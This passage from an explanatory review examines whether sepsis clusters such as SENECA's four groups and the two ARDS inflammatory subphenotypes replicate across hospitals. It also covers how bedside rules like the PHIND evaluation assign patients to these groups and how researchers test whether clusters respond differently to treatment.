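*Clinical subtypes in critically ill patients with sepsis* (2025) tested the centroids on 52,226 intensive care patients from three Dutch cohorts and MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. The second row of this table, calculated from the SENECA team's figures, includes only the original patients who went to intensive care.

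| Patients | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENECA, all visits in 2010–2012 | 33% | 27% | 27% | 13% |
| SENECA, intensive care only | 18% | 20% | 37% | 25% |
| Boston intensive care | 25% | 24% | 27% | 25% |
| Dutch intensive care, three cohorts | 2–6% | 1–5% | 49–65% | 26–48% |

Some change in the proportions was inevitable, because 85% of δ patients in SENECA went to intensive care but only 25% of α patients did. Adjusting for this brings the SENECA proportions fairly close to those in Boston, but it does not explain why the Dutch data have almost no α or β patients.

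Dutch intensive care units may admit sicker and less varied patients. Van Amstel, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering heterogeneity in sepsis*, studied 522 patients from two Dutch hospitals, 81% of whom needed a ventilator within 24 hours of admission. They also used data from the first 24 hours instead of the first six, which leaves more time for an extreme result to appear. They classified 1% of patients as α and 2% as β.

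Real groups could also be common in one place and rare in another, so these shifts in proportions don't show that the groups are artificial. Two other findings from *Clinical subtypes in critically ill patients with sepsis* are more troubling. In-hospital mortality for α, γ and δ differed between the four cohorts, so a label did not imply the same prognosis everywhere. When the researchers reran k-means in one of the Dutch cohorts and in Boston, the new groups overlapped only moderately with the original ones.

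### Rerunning the SENECA method in three European cities

Yoon and colleagues carried out the most direct replication, on 48,246 emergency admissions in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo. They used the same sepsis definition and clustering method, with 29 variables in Stockholm and Oxford and 26 in Oslo. Each patient received one label from the nearest SENECA centroid and another from the clustering at their own hospital.

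The team measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index (ARI) and with Cohen's kappa. For kappa, the researchers first had to match each local group to the SENECA group it most resembled. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of patients whose two labels match and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance, given the sizes of the groups. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

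| City | Admissions | Kappa | ARI | Lowest and highest mortality among the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 30,865 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 5% and 33% |
| Oxford | 15,575 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 7% and 21% |
| Oslo | 1,806 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 10% and 44% |

If the four groups were equal in size, these kappas would mean that 49% to 55% of patients kept their label. The rest would have been in a different group if a doctor had used the local clusters instead of SENECA's.

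The groups' clinical features also differed between SENECA and the European data. SENECA's γ patients stood out for inflammation, fever and low albumin, but in the European data these features were spread over β, γ and δ. The Stockholm and Oxford data each included a group of younger patients with low blood counts, which has no counterpart in SENECA. One of the Oslo groups stood out for reduced consciousness.

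Yoon and colleagues conclude that the four groups do not generalise and may be unsuitable for universal clinical use in their current form. Their claim that there was little consistency among the three European cities is too sweeping. When they labelled the Stockholm patients with Oxford's centroids, the ARI with Stockholm's own groups was 0.57, compared with 0.32 for Oslo's centroids and 0.30 for SENECA's. The atrial fibrillation study in the previous section had a lower ARI than 0.57 when it retrained its model on its own patients. Oslo is the weakest comparison, because its sample was small and included only patients whom a medical or sepsis response team had met on arrival.

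### Why the groups did not recur

One explanation is that the clusters were never stable. k-means works best when groups are compact and rounded, which patient groups may not be. Yoon and colleagues used consensus clustering to reduce the instability, but accept that some may remain. They also looked only for four groups, to replicate SENECA, and four may be the wrong number. Researchers need to measure how consistent each hospital's clusters are when its patients are resampled, so that they can separate instability from real differences between hospitals. A low ARI between two cities is less surprising if resampling within each city gives an ARI that is nearly as low.

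Missing data may also have shaped the original groups. When more than half the values of a variable are estimates, the clusters depend partly on the model that produced the estimates. The European data were more complete, with 13 variables in Stockholm and eight in Oxford missing more than 20% of their values. Seymour and colleagues had found similar groups after leaving out the variables with the most missing values, which counts against this explanation, but they did so only in their own hospitals.

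Some variables measured different things in SENECA and in the European hospitals. SENECA used the percentage of immature neutrophils, a type of white blood cell that the body releases early during severe infection. The European hospitals did not have this result, so Yoon and colleagues substituted the percentage of all neutrophils. The median was 7% in SENECA and between 81% and 86% in Europe. Standardising cannot make the two variables equivalent, and the percentage of immature neutrophils had helped to define the γ cluster.

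Another possibility is that patients in different countries come to hospital at different stages of sepsis and wait different lengths of time before anyone takes blood. A patient who looks like β on arrival could look like δ eight hours later. If so, the clusters partly reflect how long people had been ill. Yoon and colleagues suggest that methods using repeated measurements could help.

Mortality still differed between the groups despite these problems. The paper describes the rates in the table as those of the SENECA groups but lists them under each city's own group numbers, so it is unclear which grouping they belong to. Either way, Yoon and colleagues say that differences in mortality are to be expected when an algorithm divides patients on many variables. A team that reports a similar mortality gap in a second hospital has therefore shown very little about whether its clusters recurred,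 and needs to show that the same patients are grouped together.

### Whether a fixed rule needs natural groups

Someone who wants to use the SENECA groups could object that reclustering is the wrong test. Doctors diagnose high blood pressure with a threshold on a continuous scale, without expecting an algorithm to rediscover that threshold in each new hospital. Likewise, if a treatment helps the patients whom a fixed rule assigns to δ, it doesn't matter whether δ is a natural group.

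This is a good argument, and some researchers already use SENECA this way. *The use of logic for machine learning models in sepsis* (2026) labelled its patients, including a prospective cohort of 1,027, with the published centroids and looked for simple rules to identify δ. *Clinical subtypes in critically ill patients with sepsis* found that three blood results (lactate, bicarbonate and the liver enzyme aspartate aminotransferase) could separate δ from the other groups with 85.5% accuracy in a Dutch cohort and 82.9% in Boston. A quarter of the Boston patients were δ, so a rule that labelled nobody δ would have been 75% accurate. A simple model for all four groups classified only 62.2% of patients correctly. These studies test whether a short formula can reproduce the labels assigned by a longer one, and their results would hold even if δ were not a natural group.

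But a fixed rule can select different patients when the case mix changes. In the example with two hospitals, patients who score above 4 are labeled severe, and their average score is 6 at hospital A and 7.5 at hospital B. If a treatment works best at scores around 6, a trial at hospital A could find a benefit that patients with the same label at hospital B would not get. The differences in mortality between cohorts suggest that the SENECA labels also select different patients in different cohorts. A drug may also help δ patients less in a hospital that already treats shock earlier.

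Standardisation can also change the rule. Yoon and colleagues standardised each hospital's data separately, so a patient's label depended partly on how ill the other patients there were. To keep the rule fixed, every hospital has to use the original means and standard deviations as well as the original centroids.

If we accept the objection, we can keep the rule, but we lose the original reason for trusting it, which was that the same groups recur in other hospitals. Trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes in people whose pressure is above certain thresholds, so those thresholds are useful however they were chosen. If the sepsis groups don't recur, a sepsis label needs the same kind of evidence, from patients like those who will be given the label.

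### Competing groups in the same patients

Researchers have proposed more than 100 sepsis subtypes, according to van Amstel and colleagues, who applied four well-known schemes to 522 Dutch patients. SENECA uses clinical records. Another scheme uses three blood measurements to assign patients to two inflammatory groups taken from ARDS. The other two, MARS (four groups) and SRS (two groups), use gene activity in white blood cells.

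The team measured the association between each pair of schemes with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0, when knowing a patient's group in one scheme doesn't help predict their group in the other, to 1, when the association is as strong as possible. SENECA was almost unrelated to MARS (0.091) and SRS (0.086), and its association with the ARDS scheme was 0.366. The highest value was only 0.456, between MARS and SRS, although both schemes use gene activity.

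The four schemes may still be valid despite their low agreement. Age group and blood type, for example, are nearly unrelated, yet both matter to a doctor. Van Amstel and colleagues suggest that the schemes capture different parts of the illness and might work better in combination. However, only 17 of the 64 possible combinations contained at least ten patients. Among patients who were γ, hypoinflammatory and SRS1, hospital mortality ranged from 8% to 46% depending on the MARS group, but the intervals were wide, running from 1% to 33% for the 8% estimate.

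In these patients, 64% of the δ group were hyperinflammatory and most of the rest were hypoinflammatory. If a drug were recommended for δ patients after one trial and advised against for hypoinflammatory patients after another, a doctor could receive opposite recommendations for a patient in both groups.

Some of the competing teams have since tried to merge their schemes. In *A consensus blood transcriptomic framework for sepsis* (2025), three research groups each applied their own gene-based classification to the same 1,122 Dutch and British patients and combined the results into three consensus subtypes. This leaves fewer rival labels, but researchers still have to show that these subtypes recur in hospitals that contributed no data to them.

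### Describing patients by position instead of group

Some critical care researchers propose replacing sepsis clusters with continuous disease axes. An axis is a weighted sum of a patient's standardised measurements,

$$a_i=w_1x_{i1}+w_2x_{i2}+\dots+w_dx_{id}.$$

Principal component analysis, the usual way to find the weights, sets them so that patients differ as much as possible along the first axis. The second axis captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first. In several sepsis cohorts, the first axis mainly reflected shock, and the second mainly reflected the body's general inflammatory response. The same patterns of correlation appeared in each cohort, even though clusters from the same data agreed only modestly.

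When patients vary along a continuum, axes avoid the main weakness of clusters. In the example with two hospitals, a patient with a score of 5 is "severe" by one hospital's clusters and "mild" by the other's, but the score is 5 in both. A small error in one blood test can also move a patient into a different cluster, but it changes their position on an axis only slightly.

The drawback of an axis is that it has no built-in threshold for treatment. Somebody must eventually choose one, because a doctor has to either give a drug or withhold it. The axis along which patients vary most may also have little to do with who benefits from treatment. But a trial can at least estimate how the benefit changes along an axis without first dividing patients into groups, and an axis seems to fit the sepsis data better than four types with sharp boundaries.

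### The better record of the ARDS groups

The two ARDS subphenotypes, which came from latent class analysis of trial data, have recurred much more reliably. The hyperinflammatory group has higher levels of inflammatory proteins, more shock and higher mortality than the hypoinflammatory group. The review *Clinical Phenotyping in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (2025) reports 90-day mortality from the two trials that first revealed the groups. It was 44% in the hyperinflammatory group and 23% in the hypoinflammatory group in one trial, and 51% and 19% in the other. The ARDS groups have also passed the harder test of membership, without which these mortality gaps would be no more convincing than those in sepsis.

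Sinha, Delucchi and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis-Derived Subphenotypes are Generalizable to Observational Cohorts*, note that earlier work had found the two groups in five trials. Trials exclude many very ill patients, including most people with severe liver disease, so the team repeated the analysis on ordinary intensive care patients with ARDS, 624 in Nashville and 335 in San Francisco. Two classes fitted best in both places, and the hyperinflammatory class held 27% of patients in Nashville and 37% in San Francisco. Injury had caused ARDS in more than a quarter of the Nashville patients, and two classes still fitted best when the team excluded these patients.

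They compared these classes with labels from a formula that was built on the earlier trials and used bicarbonate and two blood proteins, interleukin-8 and protein C. In Nashville the labels agreed for 86% of patients, or 88% when the formula also included use of drugs to raise blood pressure. Putting everyone in the larger class would have given 73% agreement. If the formula assigned the same share of patients to each class as the new analysis did, the kappa would be about 0.64 to 0.69, well above the 0.32 to 0.40 for SENECA in Europe.

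Several things could explain the difference. The ARDS researchers measured inflammatory proteins directly, while SENECA relied on whatever tests staff had ordered. Two groups also have fewer boundaries for patients to cross than four. Sinha and colleagues chose variables and procedures similar to those of the earlier studies, and both cohorts came from American university hospitals, so this was an easier test than applying SENECA in three European health systems.

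*Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes* (2026) calls the two groups the most reproducible biological framework available for dividing ARDS, but also reports that they occur in ventilated patients who do not have ARDS. They may therefore describe a general state of critical illness instead of two forms of one lung disease. The groups found also depend on the data used. *Clinical Phenotyping in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* describes a study in which inflammatory groups found using fluid from the lungs did not match the groups from blood. *Advances in acute respiratory distress syndrome* (2025) cites a cluster analysis of 3,875 patients that produced three clinical groups.

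The ARDS division moves less between hospitals than SENECA's does, which gives a fixed rule a firmer basis. Its recurrence does not prove that ARDS has two natural types, since a stable pattern of correlations could lead the same method to divide a continuum in roughly the same place each time. Van Amstel and colleagues also point out a practical advantage of the SENECA groups, which would take less time and effort to identify at the bedside than groups that need protein or gene measurements.

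## Assigning new patients to clusters at the bedside

The ARDS groups recur more reliably than the sepsis groups, but researchers found them in data from completed trials. A doctor needs to know within hours which group a new patient belongs to, which requires a rule that can assign one patient at a time. Researchers then have to test the rule on current patients, because a rule that works on cleaned research data can fail on a busy ward.

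### Why the original model often cannot classify the next patient

The latent class models used to define the ARDS groups take up to 40 standardised variables, so an analyst needs the population's mean and standard deviation for each one. These are easy to calculate in a finished trial, but not for the first patient in a new hospital, and using figures from another population can change the patient's assigned group. A bicarbonate of 20 mmol/L is 0.4 standard deviations below average where the mean is 22 and the standard deviation is 5. In a hospital with sicker patients, a mean of 19 and the same standard deviation, it is 0.2 standard deviations above average. Refitting the model whenever a patient arrives would not help much, because each refit could change the labels of earlier patients.

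Clusters found in health records also often require data that isn't available right away. The ATLAS-AF clusters depend on a patient's whole record, and a patient's SENECA label is uncertain until six hours after arrival.

Sometimes the model is unavailable. *Derivation and Validation of Generalized Sepsis-induced Acute Respiratory Failure Phenotypes* uses a substitute devised to compare its own groups with the two ARDS groups, because the researchers could not obtain the trained classifier.

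### Short rules that reproduce the labels

The usual remedy is to train a simpler model to predict the cluster labels from a few measurements, treating those labels as correct. Sinha, Delucchi and colleagues (2020) did this for ARDS in *Development and Validation of Parsimonious Algorithms to Classify ARDS Phenotypes*, and one of their formulas later put 86% of patients in Nashville in the same class as latent class analysis did.

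They began with a latent class analysis of 2,022 patients from three trials, which put 29% of them in the hyperinflammatory class. Three machine learning methods then ranked the variables by how well they predicted a patient's class. Six variables ranked highly with all three methods. Four were blood proteins: interleukin-6, interleukin-8, protein C and soluble TNF receptor-1, which rises with inflammation. The other two were bicarbonate and the use of drugs to raise blood pressure. From these the team built logistic regression models, which turn a weighted sum of a patient's measurements into a probability:

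$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+b_3x_3)}}.$$

Here *p* is the probability that the patient is hyperinflammatory, $x_1$ to $x_3$ are the measurements (or their logarithms), and $b_0$ to $b_3$ are weights that the analyst estimates once and then holds constant. The formula needs no population averages, so staff can use it on a single patient.

A formula using interleukin-8, bicarbonate and protein C had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.94 in 715 patients from a fourth trial. The AUC is the chance that the formula gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen hyperinflammatory patient than to a randomly chosen hypoinflammatory one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

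The AUC of 0.94 measures how well the formula agrees with another model, latent class analysis, rather than how accurately it diagnoses a disease. Latent class analysis had formed the classes partly from the same proteins, so a formula containing the most informative of them was likely to reproduce the classes well. In the earlier example of 100 patients with no groups, a rule that checks which side of the cut a patient falls on would reproduce the k-means labels with 100% accuracy. Doctors can confirm cancer with a biopsy, but they have no comparable test for whether a patient is "really" hyperinflammatory, so evidence that the label matters has to come from patients' later outcomes.

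### Choosing a threshold

The formula gives a probability, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before a patient counts as hyperinflammatory. Sinha and colleagues compared two thresholds. One was 0.5. The other was 0.295, which gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity in the three original trials. Sensitivity is the share of hyperinflammatory patients whom the rule identifies, and specificity is the share of hypoinflammatory patients whom it correctly leaves out. These were the results in the fourth trial:

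| Threshold | Patients labelled hyperinflammatory | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 0.295 | 40% | 0.84 | 0.87 |

These figures imply that latent class analysis had put about 375 of every 1,000 patients in the hyperinflammatory class. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule identifies about 278 of them and wrongly adds 31 others. Lowering the threshold to 0.295 identifies 37 more but adds another 50 wrong labels. Sinha and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the treatment. Extra wrong labels may be acceptable for a low-risk drug, while a dangerous drug needs a higher threshold. If so, one rule may need several thresholds, and nobody can set them well without knowing something about each treatment's benefits and harms.

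### How to run a silent evaluation

In a silent evaluation, the rule for assigning clusters runs on current patients while their doctors treat them as usual, without seeing the result. At little risk to patients, this tests whether the rule works in ordinary conditions and whether patients assigned to different clusters have different outcomes.

1. Lock the rule. Write down the weights, units and threshold, any means and standard deviations, and the exact blood test or software version. Changing any of these after seeing outcomes turns the evaluation into another round of development.
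2. Fix the inputs and the time point. For each input, specify which sample counts, what to do with repeated measurements and what to do if the value is missing. Leave out anything that staff record after the moment of decision.
3. Predict the size of each group and its outcomes, and put the predictions in writing.
4. Run the rule live on every eligible patient, with the staff, equipment and data feeds that would supply it in practice.
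5. Hide the result from everyone who treats the patient. If doctors treat the groups differently because of the label, the outcomes will partly reflect that treatment.
6. Log every failed test, missing input and delay, and count the patients affected. A rule that is accurate in patients with complete data is of limited use if half of all patients have something missing.
7. Compare the group sizes and outcomes with the predictions, and recalculate a sample of labels by hand or in separate software.

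A few dozen patients can be enough to expose a software fault. Comparing outcomes takes hundreds.

### The PHIND study

*Bedside identification of subphenotypes in acute respiratory failure (PHIND)* (Reddy, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluation that followed most of these steps for the two ARDS groups. The evaluation ran from 2019 to 2023 in intensive care units at 30 centres in the UK and Ireland. *Biological subphenotypes in severe acute hypoxaemic respiratory failure* (Files, Matthay and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARC, an American study that did similar work at about the same time. Earlier studies had assigned patients to these groups only in retrospect.

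Staff took a blood sample when a patient joined the study, spun it to separate the plasma, and put the plasma in a benchtop analyser, which measured interleukin-6 and soluble TNF receptor-1 in about an hour. Staff typed both results into the study database, along with the patient's lowest arterial bicarbonate from earlier that day. The database used a published formula to calculate the patient's probability of being hyperinflammatory and assigned anyone at 0.5 or above to that group.

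The database hid the label from hospital staff, but they could see the three measurements used to calculate it. The formula was public, so a doctor could in principle have worked out the label. Reddy and colleagues accept that the measurements might have influenced care, though they think it unlikely.

The team screened 1,853 patients and recruited 525. Many were excluded because some hospitals could not collect samples from patients with COVID-19 during the pandemic. Another 348 were excluded because too much time had passed since their ARDS began. After 13 patients withdrew, 512 remained, and the assay failed in 22 of them, or about 4%. Either the machine did not calibrate or its repeat measurements disagreed, possibly because of pipetting errors or defective plates. The team then retrained staff and replaced batches of plates. A hospital without a research team might have more failures.

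The Northern Ireland Clinical Trials Unit's *PHIND Statistical Plan* (2024) sets out the assumptions that the team used to decide how many patients it needed. They can serve as predictions:

| | Assumed | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who were hyperinflammatory | 25% | 18% |
| 28-day mortality, hypoinflammatory | 17% | 23% |
| 28-day mortality, hyperinflammatory | 32% | 44% |

The main outcome was death within 60 days, which occurred in 45 of 88 hyperinflammatory patients (51%) and 111 of 398 hypoinflammatory patients (28%). The risk was 1.8 times as high in the hyperinflammatory group (95% interval 1.4 to 2.4).

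General severity of illness explains only part of this gap. After the team adjusted for age, sex and hospital, the odds of death were 2.7 times as high in the hyperinflammatory group. Also adjusting for a standard severity score and blood oxygen lowered that ratio only to 2.3. Blood oxygen was nearly the same in the two groups, so the label adds information about outlook beyond the severity of the lung failure. But the hypoinflammatory group was so much larger that it accounted for 71% of the deaths, so doctors should not take that label as reassurance.

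PHIND showed that staff can assign most patients to a group within about an hour of taking blood, and that patients' outlook differs between the groups. It did not test whether either group benefits from any treatment, because doctors chose treatments as usual. PANTHER, a randomised trial that uses the same groups, began recruiting in November 2025 to test this.

### Why PHIND found fewer hyperinflammatory patients than expected

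The shortfall from 25% to 18% matters to anyone planning a trial or a service, and it shows how much a label can depend on details outside the formula. PHIND included patients on high-flow nasal oxygen, while the trials that first identified the groups had enrolled patients on ventilators. Only 12% of the high-flow patients were hyperinflammatory, but so were only 20% of the ventilated patients, so including the high-flow group explains little of the gap. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that their patients may have had a better outlook than those in older trials. The death rates seem inconsistent with that, since 32% of PHIND patients died within 60 days, compared with 28% within 90 days in the trials behind the formula.

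The timing of the blood sample is a more convincing explanation. Patients could join PHIND up to 48 hours after the onset of ARDS, and the team later extended this to 72 hours because earlier research had found the groups stable over that period. But research that used a short formula found that the hyperinflammatory share falls during those three days as levels of inflammatory proteins drop. In ROSE, an ARDS trial that recruited patients after a median of 7.6 hours, 39.6% were hyperinflammatory. Some PHIND patients may therefore have been hyperinflammatory on the day they fell ill and hypoinflammatory by the time they gave blood. Others may have died before they could join. Reddy and colleagues recommend that future trials of treatments for the hyperinflammatory group recruit within 48 hours. The PHIND team planned to classify patients again on day 3 but has yet to publish those results.

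The threshold probably contributed too. Reddy and colleagues call 0.5 arbitrary and note that a threshold of 0.274 would probably have put more patients in the hyperinflammatory group. A strict threshold can also raise mortality in both groups. If borderline patients have an intermediate risk of death, moving them from the hyperinflammatory group to the hypoinflammatory group raises the average risk in both. This fits the pattern in the table but cannot fully explain it, because overall mortality was also higher than assumed, and moving patients between groups does not change overall mortality.

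Borderline patients may become a bigger problem as use of the formula spreads. In the 2020 study, few patients had a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, but Reddy and colleagues expect more patients to fall near the threshold in ordinary practice. They think membership is more likely a continuum and that dividing patients into two groups is probably too simple.

### How the choice of assay changes the label

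At the end of the study, the PHIND team measured the same two proteins again with ELISA, the laboratory test researchers had used when they first identified the groups, and with ELLA, an automated laboratory device. ELISA served as the reference. Probabilities based on the bedside machine agreed closely with those from ELISA, with an intraclass correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the bedside machine identified fewer hyperinflammatory patients than ELISA, and ELLA identified even fewer.

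Most of the disagreement came from soluble TNF receptor-1. The median was 5,127 pg/mL with the ELISA and 3,101 pg/mL with ELLA, about 40% lower for the same group of patients. A formula with fixed weights cannot correct for this difference. Suppose the formula uses the logarithm of the protein level with a weight of 2 (a made-up figure), and a patient has a probability of 0.60 with the ELISA. A reading 40% lower would reduce the same patient's probability to about 0.35 and change the label.

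PHIND supports one formula on one machine, so a hospital that switches to another assay has to recalibrate the formula or repeat the evaluation. Randox Laboratories made the machine and provided some of the study's funding. According to the paper, the funder had no role in the design or analysis.

### The unclear result in patients without ARDS

PHIND also recruited patients with severely low blood oxygen who did not meet the definition of ARDS because scans showed damage in only one lung. The team hoped for 300 but recruited 143 and classified 131. Of these, 17% were hyperinflammatory, almost the same share as in ARDS. Six of the 22 hyperinflammatory patients died within 60 days (27%), compared with 23 of the 109 hypoinflammatory patients (21%).

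The 95% interval for the difference of 6 percentage points runs from 14 points in the opposite direction to 26 points in the same direction as in ARDS. So the label may be unrelated to survival in these patients, or it may matter as much as it does in ARDS. SPARC also found no clear difference in mortality among patients without ARDS, but hyperinflammatory patients in that study had fewer days free of organ support. Until larger studies report, hospitals using the formula should not assume that the label means the same thing in patients with and without ARDS.

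### Rules built only from health records

A rule that used only routine measurements would need no special machine and could run automatically. Maddali, Churpek and colleagues, in *Validation and utility of ARDS subphenotypes identified by machine-learning models*, tested a classifier that predicts the two ARDS groups from vital signs and ordinary laboratory results. Its AUC against latent class labels was 0.92 in one cohort and 0.88 in another. In a separate comparison, the AUC was 0.88 when the team used data that software extracted from the health record and 0.92 when they used data that researchers curated by hand. The confidence intervals overlap, but the one for the extracted data goes as low as 0.81, so the loss of accuracy could be larger than the difference of 0.04.

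All of this work was retrospective, and Maddali and colleagues say the classifiers need prospective validation before they inform treatment. Nobody appears to have published a silent evaluation of them on the scale of PHIND. MedPath, a directory of clinical trials, lists a prospective cohort study that will compare the existing bedside models for ARDS. The study's organisers also want to learn whether the labels can guide fluids, ventilator pressure and steroids, but an observational study is poorly suited to answering that.

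A sepsis rule built only from health records has had a small silent evaluation. Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Development to implementation to evaluation* how they prepared PRECISE, a trial of intravenous fluids at six Emory Healthcare hospitals in Atlanta. Researchers had earlier divided patients with suspected infection into four groups according to how their vital signs changed over the first eight hours in hospital. Patients in the trial had to be classified sooner, so its rule uses the first recorded temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. The software standardises these values and assigns the patient to the group with the nearest centroid. Because it uses fixed means and standard deviations (92.8 and 19.0 for heart rate), a patient's label does not depend on who else is in the hospital. The trial concerns Group D, patients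 with low blood pressure but otherwise normal vital signs.

Before the trial began, the team ran the rule silently on 25 patients and recalculated each label outside the record system. In four cases a vital sign was missing, and the system had entered a zero and classified the patient anyway. This could bias the labels, because a systolic pressure of zero would count as five standard deviations below the mean and push the patient towards Group D, the only group for which the trial's software prompts doctors to change the fluid. The team changed the software to leave patients with missing values unclassified, then checked 25 more, and all 25 labels matched.

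This was a useful check of the software, and it caught a fault that no retrospective analysis would have revealed, but it was far too small to compare outcomes. Even software with an 11% error rate would label all 25 patients correctly about one time in 20. The team also compared the software with the same formula calculated elsewhere, so the match does not show that the first vital signs put patients in the same group as eight hours of measurements would. The rule also still uses impossible numbers if a nurse types them in.

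In the trial, 2,012 of 8,395 eligible patients (24%) were in Group D, reassuringly close to the 27% that *Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes in Critically Ill Patients* reports for the original data. But *Predictive Model of Dynamic Subphenotypes for 30-Day Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, a prospective study of 625 patients at a Colombian hospital, reports 69.2% in Group D. It used vital signs from the first 24 hours and described Group D as patients with low blood pressure and no other abnormality, so it may have applied a different rule under the same name. If a silent evaluation produced a gap that large, the team would need to check the formula, the units and the time window before comparing outcomes.

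## Finding out whether clusters respond differently to treatment

Knowing that one cluster has a worse outlook than another, as in PHIND, does not show which cluster a drug would help. Suppose a treatment cuts mortality from 10% to 5% in a low-risk cluster and leaves it at 50% in a high-risk cluster. A hospital that gave the treatment only to the high-risk cluster, because those patients seem to need it most, would prevent no deaths. Giving it to the low-risk cluster would prevent one death for every 20 patients treated.

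These clusters are both prognostic and predictive, meaning that they differ in outlook and in response to treatment. Researchers can measure outlook by following patients who all receive the same care, but they have to compare treated with untreated patients within each cluster to measure response.

### Defining a difference in response

Let $p_{0j}$ be the risk of death in cluster *j* without the treatment, and $p_{1j}$ the risk with it. The absolute benefit is $B_j=p_{0j}-p_{1j}$, and the relative risk is $R_j=p_{1j}/p_{0j}$. The treatment-by-cluster interaction is the difference in the treatment's effect between clusters. For a low-risk cluster *L* and a high-risk cluster *H*,

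$$\text{absolute interaction}=B_L-B_H,\qquad \text{relative interaction}=\frac{R_L}{R_H}.$$

Without an interaction, the first is 0 and the second is 1. The two scales can disagree, as these invented drugs show:

| What the drug does | Mortality, low-risk cluster | Mortality, high-risk cluster | Absolute interaction | Relative interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works only in the low-risk cluster | 10% → 5% | 50% → 50% | 5 points | 0.50 |
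| Prevents a fifth of deaths in both | 10% → 8% | 50% → 40% | −8 points | 1.00 |
| Saves 5 patients in 100 in both | 10% → 5% | 50% → 45% | 0 points | 0.56 |
| Prevents a fifth of deaths, but side effects kill 3 in 100 | 10% → 11% | 50% → 43% | −8 points | 1.28 |

A claim that clusters "respond differently" therefore means little unless the researchers name the scale. Most papers use logistic regression, which compares odds ratios, a measure close to the relative scale. Doctors need the absolute scale to work out how many patients they must treat to save one. For the second drug, that number is 50 in the low-risk cluster and 10 in the high-risk cluster.

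The second and fourth drugs also show that outlook sometimes matters to treatment. If a drug has the same relative effect in everyone, sicker patients gain more from it, and a fixed risk of side effects can outweigh the small gain in patients who are less sick. Clusters that were only prognostic could then guide treatment, but so could an ordinary severity score, which is simpler and already available to doctors. The case for clusters is much stronger if they reveal differences in response that severity does not.

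### Why hospital records give the wrong answer

The records that produced the clusters also list who received which drug and who died, but differences in response found there can be misleading because doctors chose the drugs. Suppose that a drug has no effect, and that a cluster of 1,000 patients contains 500 who are visibly deteriorating, of whom 40% will die, and 500 who look stable, of whom 10% will die. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the deteriorating patients and 20% of the stable ones. Of the 500 treated patients, 170 die (34%), compared with 80 of the 500 untreated patients (16%), so the drug seems to double mortality.

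Suppose that in a second cluster doctors give the drug regardless of how patients look, and treated and untreated patients die at the same rate. Comparing the two clusters would show a large interaction, caused entirely by how doctors chose whom to treat. Analysts can adjust for the signs of deterioration that staff recorded, but not for those that staff noticed but didn't record.

Target trial emulation is the most careful way to use such records. Researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to run, including who could join, what the treatments are, when follow-up starts and how they would compare outcomes. They then apply that protocol to the records as closely as they can. This avoids mistakes of timing. For example, if "treated" means receiving a drug at any time in the first week, patients who die before receiving it count as untreated, which makes the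 drug look protective. An emulation instead assigns patients to treatment groups at the moment follow-up starts, as a trial would.

Rajendran, Xu and colleagues used this method to study steroids in *Multicenter target trial emulation to evaluate corticosteroids for sepsis*. Their clusters grouped patients by how organ failure scores in their health records changed over 72 hours, and the team analyzed two of them, patients who improved rapidly and patients who worsened rapidly. A steroid given on the first day can affect scores through the third, so the original clusters partly reflected treatment. The team therefore trained models to predict each patient's course from the first 24 hours in intensive care, and grouped patients by the prediction. They compared patients who received no steroids with similar patients who received at least 160 mg a day of hydrocortisone, or its equivalent, around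 the time of admission.

In the main dataset, which combined two public American databases, patients on steroids had a 10% higher hazard of death within 28 days (95% interval 4% to 16%). The hazard rose only in patients predicted to improve, with no significant change in those predicted to worsen. In a second dataset, from one New York hospital, patients predicted to worsen also did worse on steroids, with a hazard ratio of 1.24 (1.05 to 1.46). The results for the group most likely to benefit therefore differed between the two datasets.

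Rajendran and colleagues also calculated E-values, which measure how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and death to explain a result away. The values ranged from 1.13 to 2.01. At the lower end, a factor that made steroids and death each 13% more likely would be enough, and a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient is failing could easily be more strongly linked to both. Before matching, 46.4% of treated patients in the main dataset had pneumonia as their source of infection, compared with 28.8% of untreated patients. The analysis also assumed that anyone discharged before day 28 was alive on day 28. The team calls the study a proof of concept, and researchers could reasonably use it to decide which groups a steroid trial should examine.

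### Scoring treatments on old data

A more elaborate way to use records is to have an algorithm score the treatments that doctors gave. Hilders, Lijović and colleagues did this in *Prediction-guided clustering for sepsis phenotyping* (2026), using records from an Amsterdam intensive care unit. They trained a neural network to summarise each patient every four hours in a way that helped predict death, length of stay, and the need for a ventilator or dialysis. They then ran k-means on the summaries from 231 admissions and obtained six clusters. Patients could move between clusters as their condition changed. Because the network was trained on outcomes, the clusters were almost certain to differ in prognosis. Patients who later died within 90 days accounted for 8.8% of the four-hour periods in one cluster and 80.4% in another.

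To look for differences in response, the team used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm estimates the value of actions from the rewards that follow them. Their version, called SARSA, goes through the recorded decisions and repeatedly applies the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here *s* is the patient's cluster and *a* is the combination of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs the patient received. The reward is *r*, and *s′* and *a′* are the next cluster and the next treatment. The constant α sets the size of each correction and γ sets the weight on later rewards. *Q* gradually approaches the average result that followed a given treatment in a given cluster under the care doctors provided.

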